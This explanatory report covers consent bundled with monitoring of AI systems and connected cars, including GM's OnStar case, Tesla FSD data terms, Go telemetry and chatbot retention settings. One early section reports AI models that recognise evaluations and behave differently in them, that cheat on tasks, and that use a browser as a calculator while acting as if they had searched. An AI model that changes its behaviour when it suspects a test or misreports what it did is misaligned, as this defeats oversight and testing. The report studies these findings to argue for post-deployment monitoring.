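# Bundling user benefits with consent to post-deployment monitoring of AI systems

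## What post-deployment monitoring is and whose agreement it needs

Post-deployment monitoring is the collection and analysis of information about an AI system's use, behaviour and effects after its release. Much of that information comes from the people who use the system, and some of it is private, such as the questions they type, the files they upload and the places they drive to. Companies often require users to agree to monitoring in order to get a benefit, such as a feature, a discount, a free tier or access to a stronger model. *Bundled consent* is agreement obtained this way.

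The WildChat research project is a simple example of this exchange. In 2023 and 2024, Wenting Zhao and colleagues gave the public free use of a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In return, users explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect their conversations and publish anonymised transcripts. The resulting public dataset contains about a million conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to estimate how often newer OpenAI models misbehave.

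In this case, OpenAI was the *provider*, the company that develops a model or offers it as a service. The research team was the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use (often the same company as the provider). Whoever typed the prompts was the *end user*. The stored conversation is a *log*, a record of an interaction, which for an AI service may include prompts, responses, actions the system took and metadata such as the time. *Telemetry* is a broader word for data that a product automatically sends to its maker about its operation and use, such as a crash report from a phone. *Retention* means keeping any of these records after the system has dealt with the request. A chatbot has to process a prompt to answer it but doesn't have to keep it afterwards, so a user can sensibly accept processing and refuse retention.

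WildChat was an unusually clear bargain because the person who typed was also the person who agreed, and knew what would happen to the text. In commercial services, the person typing may not be the one who agreed, or the person who agreed may not know what will happen to the text.

### Three kinds of information and who holds them

Definitions of post-deployment monitoring differ in scope. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include any measurement taken once a system is at least partly in operation, but exclude wider social and economic trends. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, include those trends and distinguish three kinds of information by where in the supply chain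 it arises. A later review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), uses the same three kinds.

*Integration and model use* covers how models are built into applications, which companies build on them and which industries adopt them. The model host, the company that runs the model on its servers and answers requests from applications, usually has this information. It can count requests by region or sector.

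*Application use* concerns what people do with a particular product, including what they want from it, which tools the system calls on their behalf, and what the chat logs contain. The application developer usually holds this information. One example from Stein and colleagues is Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that runs on GPT-4. Duolingo receives the learner's data, but the model's host also receives and processes it. Learners and application developers often expect the host to respect their privacy, but the host may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring and commercial reasons.

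*Incidents and impacts* are harms, near misses and slower effects on things like employment. No company in the chain sees most of this, and Stein and colleagues think it is usually better observed from outside, through incident reports, surveys of affected people and economic statistics. Companies do know how many requests they declined and how many accounts they closed, but requiring them to report those numbers may give them a reason to detect less misuse.

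One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it holds nearly everything a log can contain. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it and other firms build on it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, and then there is no host to collect data at scale.

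The kind of information collected largely determines who must agree to monitoring. A count of requests per industry identifies no individual, and the objections to sharing it come from businesses that fear revealing a gap in the market to competitors. Stein and colleagues call the analysis of chat logs the most privacy-sensitive policy they discuss, and say it could be done either with data that users consent to donate or with techniques that protect their identities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) likewise calls for informed consent or rigorous anonymisation.

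That "or" means consent is one route among several (European data protection law has its own list of permitted grounds, called legal bases). But anonymising makes safety work harder. Stein and colleagues want investigators to connect an incident with the use that led to it, and they cannot trace a harmed person's case back to a particular conversation from a table of totals. Detailed records make this possible, but they are also the records for which companies most need someone's agreement.

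### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers have a safety reason to ask users for logs because they cannot learn everything from tests. Rao and colleagues explain that tests before release take place mostly in controlled settings, whereas real use brings a range of people, tools and situations that no tester anticipates. The same input can also produce different outputs. Problems that have surfaced after release include false claims, security exploits and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

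Williams and colleagues at OpenAI name three weaknesses of traditional safety tests: the tests cover too few situations, they over-represent difficult or adversarial prompts, and models can recognise them. To measure the third, they had a separate instance of GPT-5.2 read records of the model's behaviour and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations.

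Newer models often raise, unprompted, the possibility that they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

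A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so the 96% does not by itself invalidate the test. A different measurement comes closer to showing that a model acted on it. Anthropic had an automated judge look in the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and the judge found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) quotes this figure and complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

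AI models seem to behave better in tests than in real use in some cases, and worse in others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did, and a false account of the purpose shifted results in the opposite direction from a true one. The line in peralice's experiment partly revealed the purpose, which may be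 why it had an effect. Because test results can err in either direction, nobody can correct them by a fixed amount, and someone has to look at real use.

Monitoring is still needed as tests improve, because the better tests rely on logs of real use. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, let the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. Where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts on the categories where both applied. But it badly underestimated what they call "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the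 real rate was 35.2, and it took records from after the release to reveal the error. A simulation of one million conversations will also probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

The case for monitoring after release is therefore strong, but monitoring may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, find that some of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening faster than they expected. Governments want more monitoring. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists the instruments, including the EU AI Act, which requires monitoring and serious-incident reports for high-risk systems once they are on the market. This duty falls on companies and does not establish that a particular user has agreed to be monitored.

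### One log, four purposes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her mother can safely take two medicines together, and the company keeps the exchange. A safety team could check whether the answer was dangerous and whether the model gives other people similar answers. This is *safety monitoring*, which looks for misuse, harm or unintended system behaviour, mostly with automated tools and few human readers. A product team could use the same log to learn that people rephrase medical questions several times before they get a usable reply. Engineers could use the exchange to train the next model. An advertising department could infer that someone in the household takes blood-pressure tablets.

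The company could put the same log to any of these uses, but they affect the woman differently. Product improvement often needs only counts. Advertising aimed at her needs a profile that stays linked to her, and so does some safety work, since a company that wants to stop a repeat abuser must know which requests came from the same account. Training is the hardest use to reverse, because deleting the log later doesn't change the trained model. The uses also benefit different people: safety monitoring may protect strangers, while advertising mainly earns the company money. She might happily agree to a safety check and be appalled by the advertisement, so the company can't infer from her consent to the check that she would accept the other uses.

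Actual permissions do not always follow these lines. For their main study, which was about safety, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They left out business traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The safety figures therefore also left out anyone who had refused permission because they disliked the idea of training. With a separate choice for each purpose, those users could have refused training and still been included in the safety study.

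### The people in the record

The woman with the question is both the account holder and the end user, but at work these roles belong to different parties. For example, a recruiter might paste a job applicant's CV into an AI screening tool. Stein and colleagues single out this use because such tools may discriminate against applicants based on their names.

The employer holds the account, accepted the terms, and receives any discount or extra feature. The recruiter is the end user, and the log records how she phrases things, when she works and what she gets wrong. She can hardly decline the monitoring if the tool is part of her job. The applicant is a third party whose name and career are also in the log. He never saw the terms and gets nothing from the discount, although he would gain the most if the monitoring uncovered bias. The employer's acceptance of the terms cannot replace the applicant's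 agreement, and it is not enough by itself to replace the recruiter's.

An employer may also be the provider. To test their method on coding agents, Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding tool. For the ChatGPT conversations, they used software to remove account identifiers and other identifying details before any analysis. Steps like this protect third parties after the fact, which is probably the most anyone can do for people the company has no way to ask.

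### Four ways to attach monitoring to a benefit

Bundles differ in what a person loses by saying no.

Under a *condition of access*, a person who refuses monitoring gets no service. A commercial example is Anthropic's "covered models", for which the company requires extra safeguards, including log retention by default, because of their capabilities. How much pressure the condition puts on users depends on the alternatives. Refusing is an inconvenience if a comparable product comes without the condition, but users have much less choice if only the monitored product can do the job.

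A *payment or discount* leaves the service available to those who refuse, at a higher price. People can at least see what the company will give for their data. WildChat comes close to a condition of access, since nobody could use its chatbot without agreeing, but GPT-4 was on sale elsewhere, so users in effect received a discount. The distinction also depends on income, because a paid version is no alternative for someone who cannot afford it.

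Some features cannot work without the data, which is called *technical dependence*. A navigation system has to know where the car is, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has to store something about them. A user who refuses loses that feature, and rewriting the contract would not change this. But this argument covers only the data the feature needs. Giving directions requires the car's current position, not a year's archive of journeys, let alone passing that archive to an insurer. One can test a company's claim that a feature needs data by checking, for each item, whether the feature would fail if the company didn't collect it or deleted it sooner.

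Finally, under a *default setting*, monitoring runs until the user switches it off. To refuse, the user only has to find the switch, and the product works as before. This is hardly a bundle, because the user keeps the benefit either way. It belongs with the others because people who start using a product for its benefits are also monitored, often without making any decision about it, and the company may then treat their silence as agreement.

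The four can occur together. A free chatbot might log conversations by default, need some of them for its memory feature, and offer a paid plan with shorter retention, all under terms that the user accepts with one click.

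## Connected cars: driving data in exchange for services and features

Carmakers offered services in exchange for data years before ChatGPT appeared, and US regulators have traced where some of that data went. A *connected car* has a built-in modem that lets the manufacturer send help after a crash, supply live traffic information and update the car's software. The car also sends back telemetry about how people drive it. Drivers notice the services but can't see the telemetry unless the company shows it to them.

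### From the sensors to the insurer

Tesla's *Disclaimers*, a page of the Model 3 manual, lists what the car's electronic modules record, including braking, acceleration, speed, direction, location, charging, fault codes and the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to each car. The car stores these records and periodically transmits data to Tesla. A separate crash recorder keeps data from around a collision, typically 30 seconds or less. Reading it takes special equipment and access to the car, although Tesla can sometimes read it remotely.

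Programs in the car determine which readings it sends and how often. General Motors (GM) calls these programs "tasks", and they can start collecting data as soon as the driver turns on the ignition. The car's modem sends the readings to GM's storage systems. GM has passed them to *consumer reporting agencies*, which compile files on individuals for businesses such as insurers, and to data companies, which licensed them to their own customers.

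GM asked customers about their driving data once, when they set up the connected service at the dealership. Some cars also had a menu setting that masked their location, but it was off by default. Nobody asked drivers again when GM passed the data to a data company, or when that company passed it to an insurer. Lexus treats buying or leasing a car with its connected services as agreement to its privacy notice, so it doesn't have to ask at all, though owners can opt out afterwards.

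### General Motors and OnStar Smart Driver

The most detailed public account of this trade comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in what it called its first action on connected-vehicle data. The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in final form in January 2026, concerns GM's connected service, OnStar, and its Smart Driver feature. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

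OnStar began in 1996 as a way to reach an operator who could pass information to emergency services. GM fitted newer modules and 4G connections to some cars from the 2015 model year, and one of its executives told investors that 4G greatly increased the amount of data the company could collect from a car. GM needed customers to enrol before it could collect this data.

Customers enrolled at the dealership, on three screens, after buying or leasing the car. On the first screen, they had to accept OnStar's terms to start a trial or prepaid plan. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that declining would deactivate "all services", including automatic crash response and emergency services. GM didn't explain what else "all services" covered, or what data it would continue to collect from someone who refused.

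The second screen had a single pair of buttons for two unrelated features, so customers who wanted alerts about tyre pressure, oil changes and theft also had to accept Smart Driver. GM instructed dealers to present Smart Driver as one of the notifications that help maintain the vehicle, although it had nothing to do with maintenance. The third screen, a summary, listed "Notifications" but not Smart Driver, so a customer who took a printout home could not have learned from it that they had enrolled. A *New York Times* reporter who had been through the process wrote that she and her husband did not recall seeing the second screen. GM enrolled customers this way until at least late April 2024.

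In return, drivers could earn badges, keep up "streaks" and read comments on their driving. GM told them that it collected data on events such as hard braking to give them information about their driving, and that it did not intend the feature to assess whether they obeyed traffic laws. It did not tell them on the consent screens that it would sell the data.

GM recorded far more detail than a driver would need for a badge. One program sent GM each car's position, speed and heading, with the time, every three seconds. GM's contracts with buyers called for coordinates precise to about 11 centimetres. From 2019 the records also carried an identifier linked to the VIN, which let a buyer connect one car's trips over months. In one case the FTC could follow a car as it circled a hospital parking garage. GM first ran this program on selected vehicles for internal purposes, but by 2018 its privacy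 assessments listed "data monetization" as the main purpose. It later expanded the program from around 500,000 vehicles to about nine million, as a contract with one buyer required. The FTC connects this program with OnStar generally, so declining Smart Driver apparently would not have stopped it.

Smart Driver's own program recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and whether people wore seat belts. GM sold these events, with customers' names and addresses, to two consumer reporting agencies, Verisk (under a 2016 contract) and LexisNexis (from 2019). The agencies' reports typically covered six months, and LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. GM also supplied location and driving data to Wejo, a British data company, and then to Jacobs, a Texas consulting firm that acquired Wejo's assets in 2024. With GM's approval, Wejo and Jacobs licensed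 the location data to other businesses for purposes such as transport planning, outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. At one point, Wejo's customers could also learn which radio station a driver had on.

Many drivers learned of the reports only when an insurer refused to cover them, cancelled their policy or raised their premium. "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company," one driver told GM. GM ended its agreements with Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and closed Smart Driver that June. When the FTC announced the case in January 2025, GM said its commitments went "above and beyond existing law" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

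The FTC concluded that GM lacked these customers' informed consent, even though they had pressed a button marked "I Accept". The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 13 January 2026, therefore requires GM to obtain express consent before it collects, uses or discloses a customer's location or driving behaviour, with a separate consent for each unrelated feature. The request must be separate from the privacy policy and tell customers what data GM wants, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent. GM's old second screen would not meet these requirements.

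The order lasts 20 years, or longer if the government later brings a case over a violation. For the first five years, GM may not disclose the data to consumer reporting agencies, even with the driver's consent. While the order is in force, customers can request copies or deletion of their data, and can turn off location collection if their car has the technology to do so. GM must also publish how long it keeps each type of data, and must delete data it already held unless the customer agrees to let GM keep it or an exception applies.

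GM also may not degrade a product to penalise a customer for refusing, unless the product technically needs the data. This rule is a legal version of the test for technical dependence.

However, the FTC did not require GM to get consent to help emergency responders, investigate possible defects, carry out recalls or do research that makes its products safer. GM can share research data with outsiders only in de-identified form, and marketing does not count as research. These rules separate safety monitoring from the sale of data much more clearly than GM's screens did. But the research exemption also covers developing and improving products, which customers may think benefits the company rather than them.

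The order includes no fine, but in late October 2026 GM agreed to pay three dozen states $220 million over the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. That is about $21 per driver, though the money goes to the states. *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026) reports a separate $12.75 million agreement with California.

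### Tesla's exchange of data for early software

Tesla is more open about what it wants from drivers. In return, it offers early access to new versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that steers, brakes and navigates in city traffic while the driver remains responsible.

Tesla owners once had to qualify for FSD by driving well. When they pressed a request button, Tesla examined their driving data and Safety Score, a rating from 0 to 100. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla rolls out the most awaited “Request FSD Beta” button feature* lists the criteria: collision warnings, hard braking (losing more than 6.7 miles per hour in one second), aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Electrek (2021) reported that in November 2021 Tesla began requiring drivers who enabled the test version of FSD to let it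 collect VIN-linked images from the outside and cabin cameras after a collision or other serious safety risk. Tesla had previously stressed that its footage was anonymous.

Drivers no longer need a minimum score to get access. Tesla opened the test version to every North American buyer in November 2022, according to TechYes (2022). Before that, drivers had typically needed a minimum score and 100 miles on Autopilot. Under the current instructions in Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver must acknowledge a warning, watch a video and pass a short quiz.

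Tesla owners can still exchange data for the earliest versions of FSD. When Tesla relaunched its Early Access Program in the United States in April 2025, it asked owners to let it review their car's past data to decide whether they were eligible and, while they were enrolled, collect detailed data linked to the VIN, including GPS location, outside camera footage and cabin images, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla launches FSD Early Access Program in the US* (2025). Singh, in *Tesla Begins Inviting Users to FSD Early Access Program*, notes that early versions are usually less stable and potentially less safe, so members take on extra risk as well as giving up privacy. They can leave the programme through the app.

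These terms go well beyond what Tesla asks of other owners. In its *Customer Privacy Notice*, updated in February 2026, Tesla promises not to link driving data to an owner's identity by default and not to keep a history of where they have been. It collects road footage for training only from owners who turn on the Data Sharing setting. Those clips last up to 30 seconds, and Tesla promises to keep them anonymous. But after a serious event such as a collision, the car automatically records a short clip for Tesla with the VIN attached.

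Tesla owners lose more features and services as they refuse more data collection. Switching off Data Sharing stops the training clips but leaves FSD available. A related switch controls road data, which some features, such as real-time traffic, rely on. To stop all collection, an owner must ask Tesla to deactivate the car's connectivity, which ends over-the-air updates, remote services and the app's connection to the car. Tesla warns that it could then no longer alert the owner to faults as they arise, and that the car may suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". Some of these losses are technically unavoidable, since a car with no connection can't download an update. But a car can download updates without reporting how someone drives it, and the only complete opt-out Tesla describes ends both.

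A company can monitor someone without keeping a record, as Tesla's cabin camera shows. While FSD is running, the camera checks that the driver is watching the road, and the driver can't disable this check. Ordinary users can separately choose whether to share cabin data with Tesla, but for Early Access members, sharing it was a condition of membership.

Tesla now also uses the Safety Score to set monthly premiums for its own car insurance, except in California. In the current version, described in Tesla's *Safety Score*, miles driven with FSD engaged count as a perfect 100, so owners can raise their score by letting the software drive.

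Since April 2026 Tesla has also required drivers to explain why they took over from FSD. A prompt stays on the screen until the driver chooses a reason or records a voice note. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reports that some drivers tap any option to clear the prompt. Tesla presumably gets more answers this way, but it can't easily tell which are true.

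### How drivers justify the exchange

*Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) draws on interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with 16 US drivers about how they made sense of this kind of monitoring. Twelve drove Teslas, two drove Polestars, one drove a Chevrolet Bolt and one drove a Mitsubishi Outlander. Perry and Ammari call these autonomous vehicles, but most of the systems are driver assistance. All the drivers had used their cars at least three times a week for six months. The researchers developed their categories from the transcripts rather than from a fixed list.

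Only three participants expressed specific privacy concerns about their cars, and even those concerns were fairly abstract. One driver who had never worried about it said, "Maybe I should be but I'm not." Trust in the manufacturer came up in 14 interviews. Ten participants thought the company needed the data to improve its software. At least 13 compared the car with phones and websites that already collected plenty of data about them.

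Participants often defended the cabin camera on the grounds that a self-driving car has to see the road, which is a reason for outward-facing cameras rather than a cabin camera. Several also noted that they had no choice. One said that access to the cabin camera was "non-negotiable" for anyone who wanted the test version of FSD.

Perry and Ammari interpret much of this as *digital resignation*, in which people want to control their data but believe they can't. They concede that some participants may simply value the improvements. The interviews can't settle which explanation is right, because they were with people who had already bought the cars and would have missed anyone who refused the bargain. The study is better for learning what reasons drivers give than for estimating how common those reasons are. It also suggests that giving people information may not be enough. One participant,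 a privacy researcher in California, managed to get her car's log, which included its speed second by second. The detail surprised her, but she struggled to say what harm it might do.

The paper argues that mandatory monitoring is a choice, not a technical necessity. It draws on the work of science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe to suggest that manufacturers could train their software with simulation, anonymised fleet data or opt-in testing.

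Manufacturers reply that rare events on the road show up only in large fleets. Tesla tells owners that the more its fleet learns about road conditions, the better their cars will drive themselves. The arithmetic supports this argument. An event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about a thousand times in the 10 billion miles that Electrek says drivers have covered with FSD, while a test fleet driving one million miles would probably never encounter it. Engineers can replay a rare event repeatedly in a simulator, but only after someone has recorded or imagined it.

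This is a good argument for a large fleet, but it doesn't show that monitoring must be compulsory or that footage must identify the owner. Tesla's training clips are anonymous and come from owners who opted in. A VIN is useful for the narrower purpose of following up a particular crash or fault. A large fleet also doesn't guarantee a fair safety comparison. Tesla acknowledges in its *Article 39* dashboard that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather or time of day.

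### Passengers, borrowers and later owners

Even a careful agreement with the buyer doesn't cover the other people who ride in the car, borrow it or later own it. Manufacturers tend to make the owner responsible for informing these people or getting their consent. Volkswagen's *Privacy Statement* (2026) requires owners to notify any additional drivers of the company's privacy practices. Tesla makes the owner responsible for confirming that occupants consent to sound detection. Few owners are likely to go through a privacy notice before giving a colleague a lift, and if they don't, the passenger hasn't consented just because the owner was responsible for asking.

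A company can ask passengers directly when it has a relationship with them. Riders in Tesla's driverless taxis can choose in the app whether to share cabin camera data, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. Passengers in a private car don't have their own setting for this.

People who borrow a car can also create records about someone else. The data that GM sold to LexisNexis named the enrolled customer and the car, but not the driver. If a woman lent her car to her son and he braked hard, the braking could have appeared in a report that her insurer used.

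Second-hand buyers may never see an enrolment screen. GM's dealers took buyers of used cars through the process, but private sales don't involve a dealer. Tesla recommends a factory reset before a sale, which removes the seller's personal data but doesn't obtain the buyer's agreement to future collection. Under Lexus's wording, a second-hand buyer could agree to the privacy notice just by paying for the car. The FTC's order excludes vehicles that belong to businesses, rental companies and government bodies, so employees who drive company cars don't get its protections, even though they probably had little say over the terms.

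The customers who did accept GM's terms had a different problem because GM later put their data to new uses. OnStar began as an emergency service, and GM created its location-tracking program for internal use before it began selling the data. In a 2020 court filing that the FTC quotes, a trade group to which GM belongs warned that the data used to find a car after an accident could also reveal its owner's driving habits. A driver might gladly let a company locate the car after a crash without wanting an insurer to know about every hard stop. Once the company has the data, though, the driver can refuse a new use only if someone makes the company ask again.

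## Apps and consumer chatbots: defaults, free tiers and payment for data

Carmakers can have a dealer show buyers a consent screen, but software developers usually have only an installer or a settings menu. It therefore matters a lot whether they collect data until users object or wait until users agree. The team behind Go, a programming language developed at Google, publicly debated this choice in 2023. The engineer leading the project published his reasoning and calculations, and the team later reported how many people had agreed.

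### The dispute over Go telemetry

In *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (2023), the engineer Russ Cox argued that the tools programmers use to build Go software should report on how well they are working, because bug reports and surveys miss too much. For example, a fault in a 2020 release made Macs require Apple's Xcode tools to build even a trivial web server. The Mac displayed a box explaining how to install Xcode, users accepted this as normal, and nobody reported the fault before the team found it in late 2022. The team's tests had missed it because they ran in a modified environment that users didn't have. With telemetry, the team would have seen that every Mac running the new version failed to find its pre-built files.

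Cox's design called for collecting very little data. Each installation would count events, such as uses of a feature, in a weekly file on the user's computer. A random sample of installations would then send some of the totals to Google, without any user or machine identifier, and the Go team would publish every report it received. Collection would be on by default, but users could turn it off with one command, and a new installation would send nothing for at least a week to give them time to do so.

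He calculated that the team needed only about 16,000 reports to estimate a figure, such as the share of installations that use a feature, to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. The usual sample-size formula is z²p(1 − p)/e², where e is the acceptable error, p is the true share and z depends on the confidence level. With e = 0.01, z = 2.576 and the worst case of p = 0.5, it gives about 16,600. The formula doesn't include the total number of users, so each person reports less often as more people take part. With two million installations, each would send less than one report a year on average.

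Many Go programmers still objected to the plan to collect telemetry by default. Jan Mercl replied within about half an hour to Cox's *Go and telemetry* (2023), the mailing-list message that announced the plan. He liked the approach but called opting out "a non-starter". According to the news report *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default*, the Go team at first refused to make collection opt-in because it expected too few people to join for the data to be very useful.

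After 16 days, Cox changed his proposal for Go telemetry from on by default to opt-in. In *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023), he recalled that several people had told him they would gladly turn the system on, but would turn it off if it was on by default. Others worried that someone could identify a company from its unusual configuration in the published reports. Cox also feared that other projects would cite Go to justify collecting far more sensitive data by default.

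Asking users first means that fewer take part, so each participating installation has to report more often. With a million installations taking part, each would report in 1.6% of weeks, or less than once a year. With 100,000, each would report in 16% of weeks, or about every six weeks. One person suggested that, since users would be agreeing, the team could collect much more from them, including their location and every command they ran. Cox called this indefensible because the team did not need the information.

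The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*, published in September 2024, reports that only around 100 people turned on uploading after the first release, and hardly any of them used Windows. The team then showed a prompt to 5% of the people who wrote Go in the VS Code editor, which raised participation to about 1,800 a week. The formula above gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for a random sample of that size, but this sample wasn't random and contained too many VS Code users.

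It was still very good at finding bugs. The developers had added checks for conditions they believed could never occur, and the reports showed that many did. Many of the resulting bugs were real faults, such as missing cross-references, that users would probably never have reported. One report is enough to show that a fault exists, even if the people who send reports are unusual, but estimating how common the fault is, or ruling it out, takes a representative sample. Cox wrote that if 10,000 visible systems all work properly, a problem affecting even 5% of all systems is extremely unlikely. That is true only if the problem isn't concentrated among people who don't take part, and a fault limited to Windows could easily have gone undetected among the first 100 volunteers.

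### What the chatbot settings control

A chatbot log may contain someone's medical history or an unsent letter to a spouse, which is far more personal than a week of event counts from a programmer. Yet the big chatbot companies mostly use the kind of default that Cox gave up, where users are included unless they opt out.

In ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, a setting named "Improve the model for everyone" lets OpenAI train models on the user's conversations and is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can switch it off and keep their chat history, so they lose very little by refusing. A separate setting in Codex, the coding tool, covers training on the user's wider coding environment. Paying for Plus or Pro doesn't change the default for conversations, but it does affect advertising, since OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) provides for personalised ads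 only on the Free and Go plans.

Gemini users give up more by refusing. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the "Keep activity" setting controls both whether Google saves chats in the user's account and whether it trains models on them. While it is on, human reviewers also read some of the chats. A user who turns it off loses the saved history of new chats, the connection to Google Workspace (including Gmail), and the ability to give Gemini tasks to carry out in a remote browser. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* adds that the user can't return to a conversation after 72 hours.

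Gemini has to read a mailbox to find an email in it, and Google has to store a conversation if the user wants to reopen it later, but neither feature technically depends on training a model on the conversation. ChatGPT already offers history without training. Google itself separates saving a conversation from training on it for sound and video. It doesn't use recordings from Gemini Live, the spoken version, to improve its services unless the user turns on another setting, although "Keep activity" still covers the transcripts. Users who leave "Keep activity" on can also discuss something private in a temporary chat, which Google doesn't use for training.

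Refusing training has very different effects on how long each company keeps a chat. The periods below come from Google's notice, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for Claude users who refuse, Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its new terms.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| User allows training | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to five years in training systems, de-identified | 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
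| User refuses training | Until the user deletes the chat | 30 days | 72 hours |
| User deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years |

At OpenAI, then, refusing training does nothing to shorten retention, and someone who wants both has to delete chats or use temporary ones.

All three companies also make an exception for feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic keeps the conversation for five years. Google can take the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files, and keeps what its reviewers see for up to three years. This is awkward for safety, because a woman who gets a dangerous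 answer about her mother's medicines has good reason to report it, but using the button also hands over everything else she typed in that conversation.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user turns off a setting. The change, announced on 28 August 2025, applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions from those accounts, but not to business, government or education customers or to the API.

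New users choose during sign-up. Existing users got a pop-up window. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants, describes a prominent "Accept" button for the new terms and, in smaller type, a switch labelled "Help improve Claude" that was already on. Users could press "Not now" to put off the decision until a deadline. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* gave the deadline as 28 September, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) now gives it as 8 October. After that, users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

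Users therefore had to make a choice to keep their access, but they could choose no and carry on. That is much better than GM's second screen, where drivers had to accept Smart Driver to get alerts about their tyres. Anthropic also interrupted people to ask, so they had a chance to notice. But a user in a hurry could press the big button and agree to training without touching the switch. Cox had planned a stricter design for Go's graphical installers, with a separate button for each answer and no default that people could click through.

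Users who agreed to training also accepted an increase in data retention from 30 days to five years, which Anthropic said would support model development and safety improvements. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. Users who later opt out can stop Anthropic from using their past and future chats in new training, but Anthropic won't remove those chats from training runs already in progress or from finished models.

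Anthropic told users that agreeing to share their chats would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the chats would also make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The second reason is plausible, because a *classifier*, an automated system that sorts content into categories such as harmful and harmless, needs examples of ordinary use as well as abuse. Anthropic can find false alarms by reviewing flagged conversations, but it needs unflagged ones to find what the classifier missed.

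But one switch controls both purposes, so users can't agree to the safety work and refuse the commercial training. Anthropic also didn't say how much more accurate the detection would become, so users couldn't weigh the safety benefit against five years of storage.

### Safety monitoring after an opt-out

Refusing training doesn't stop a company from looking at a user's chats, though people might reasonably think it does. When "Keep activity" is off, Google still uses chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public, and it does the same with temporary chats. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety, and it may keep the data for longer if it bans an account or specific content.

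Anthropic may analyse conversations that its automated systems flag and use them to train safety models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. If the systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

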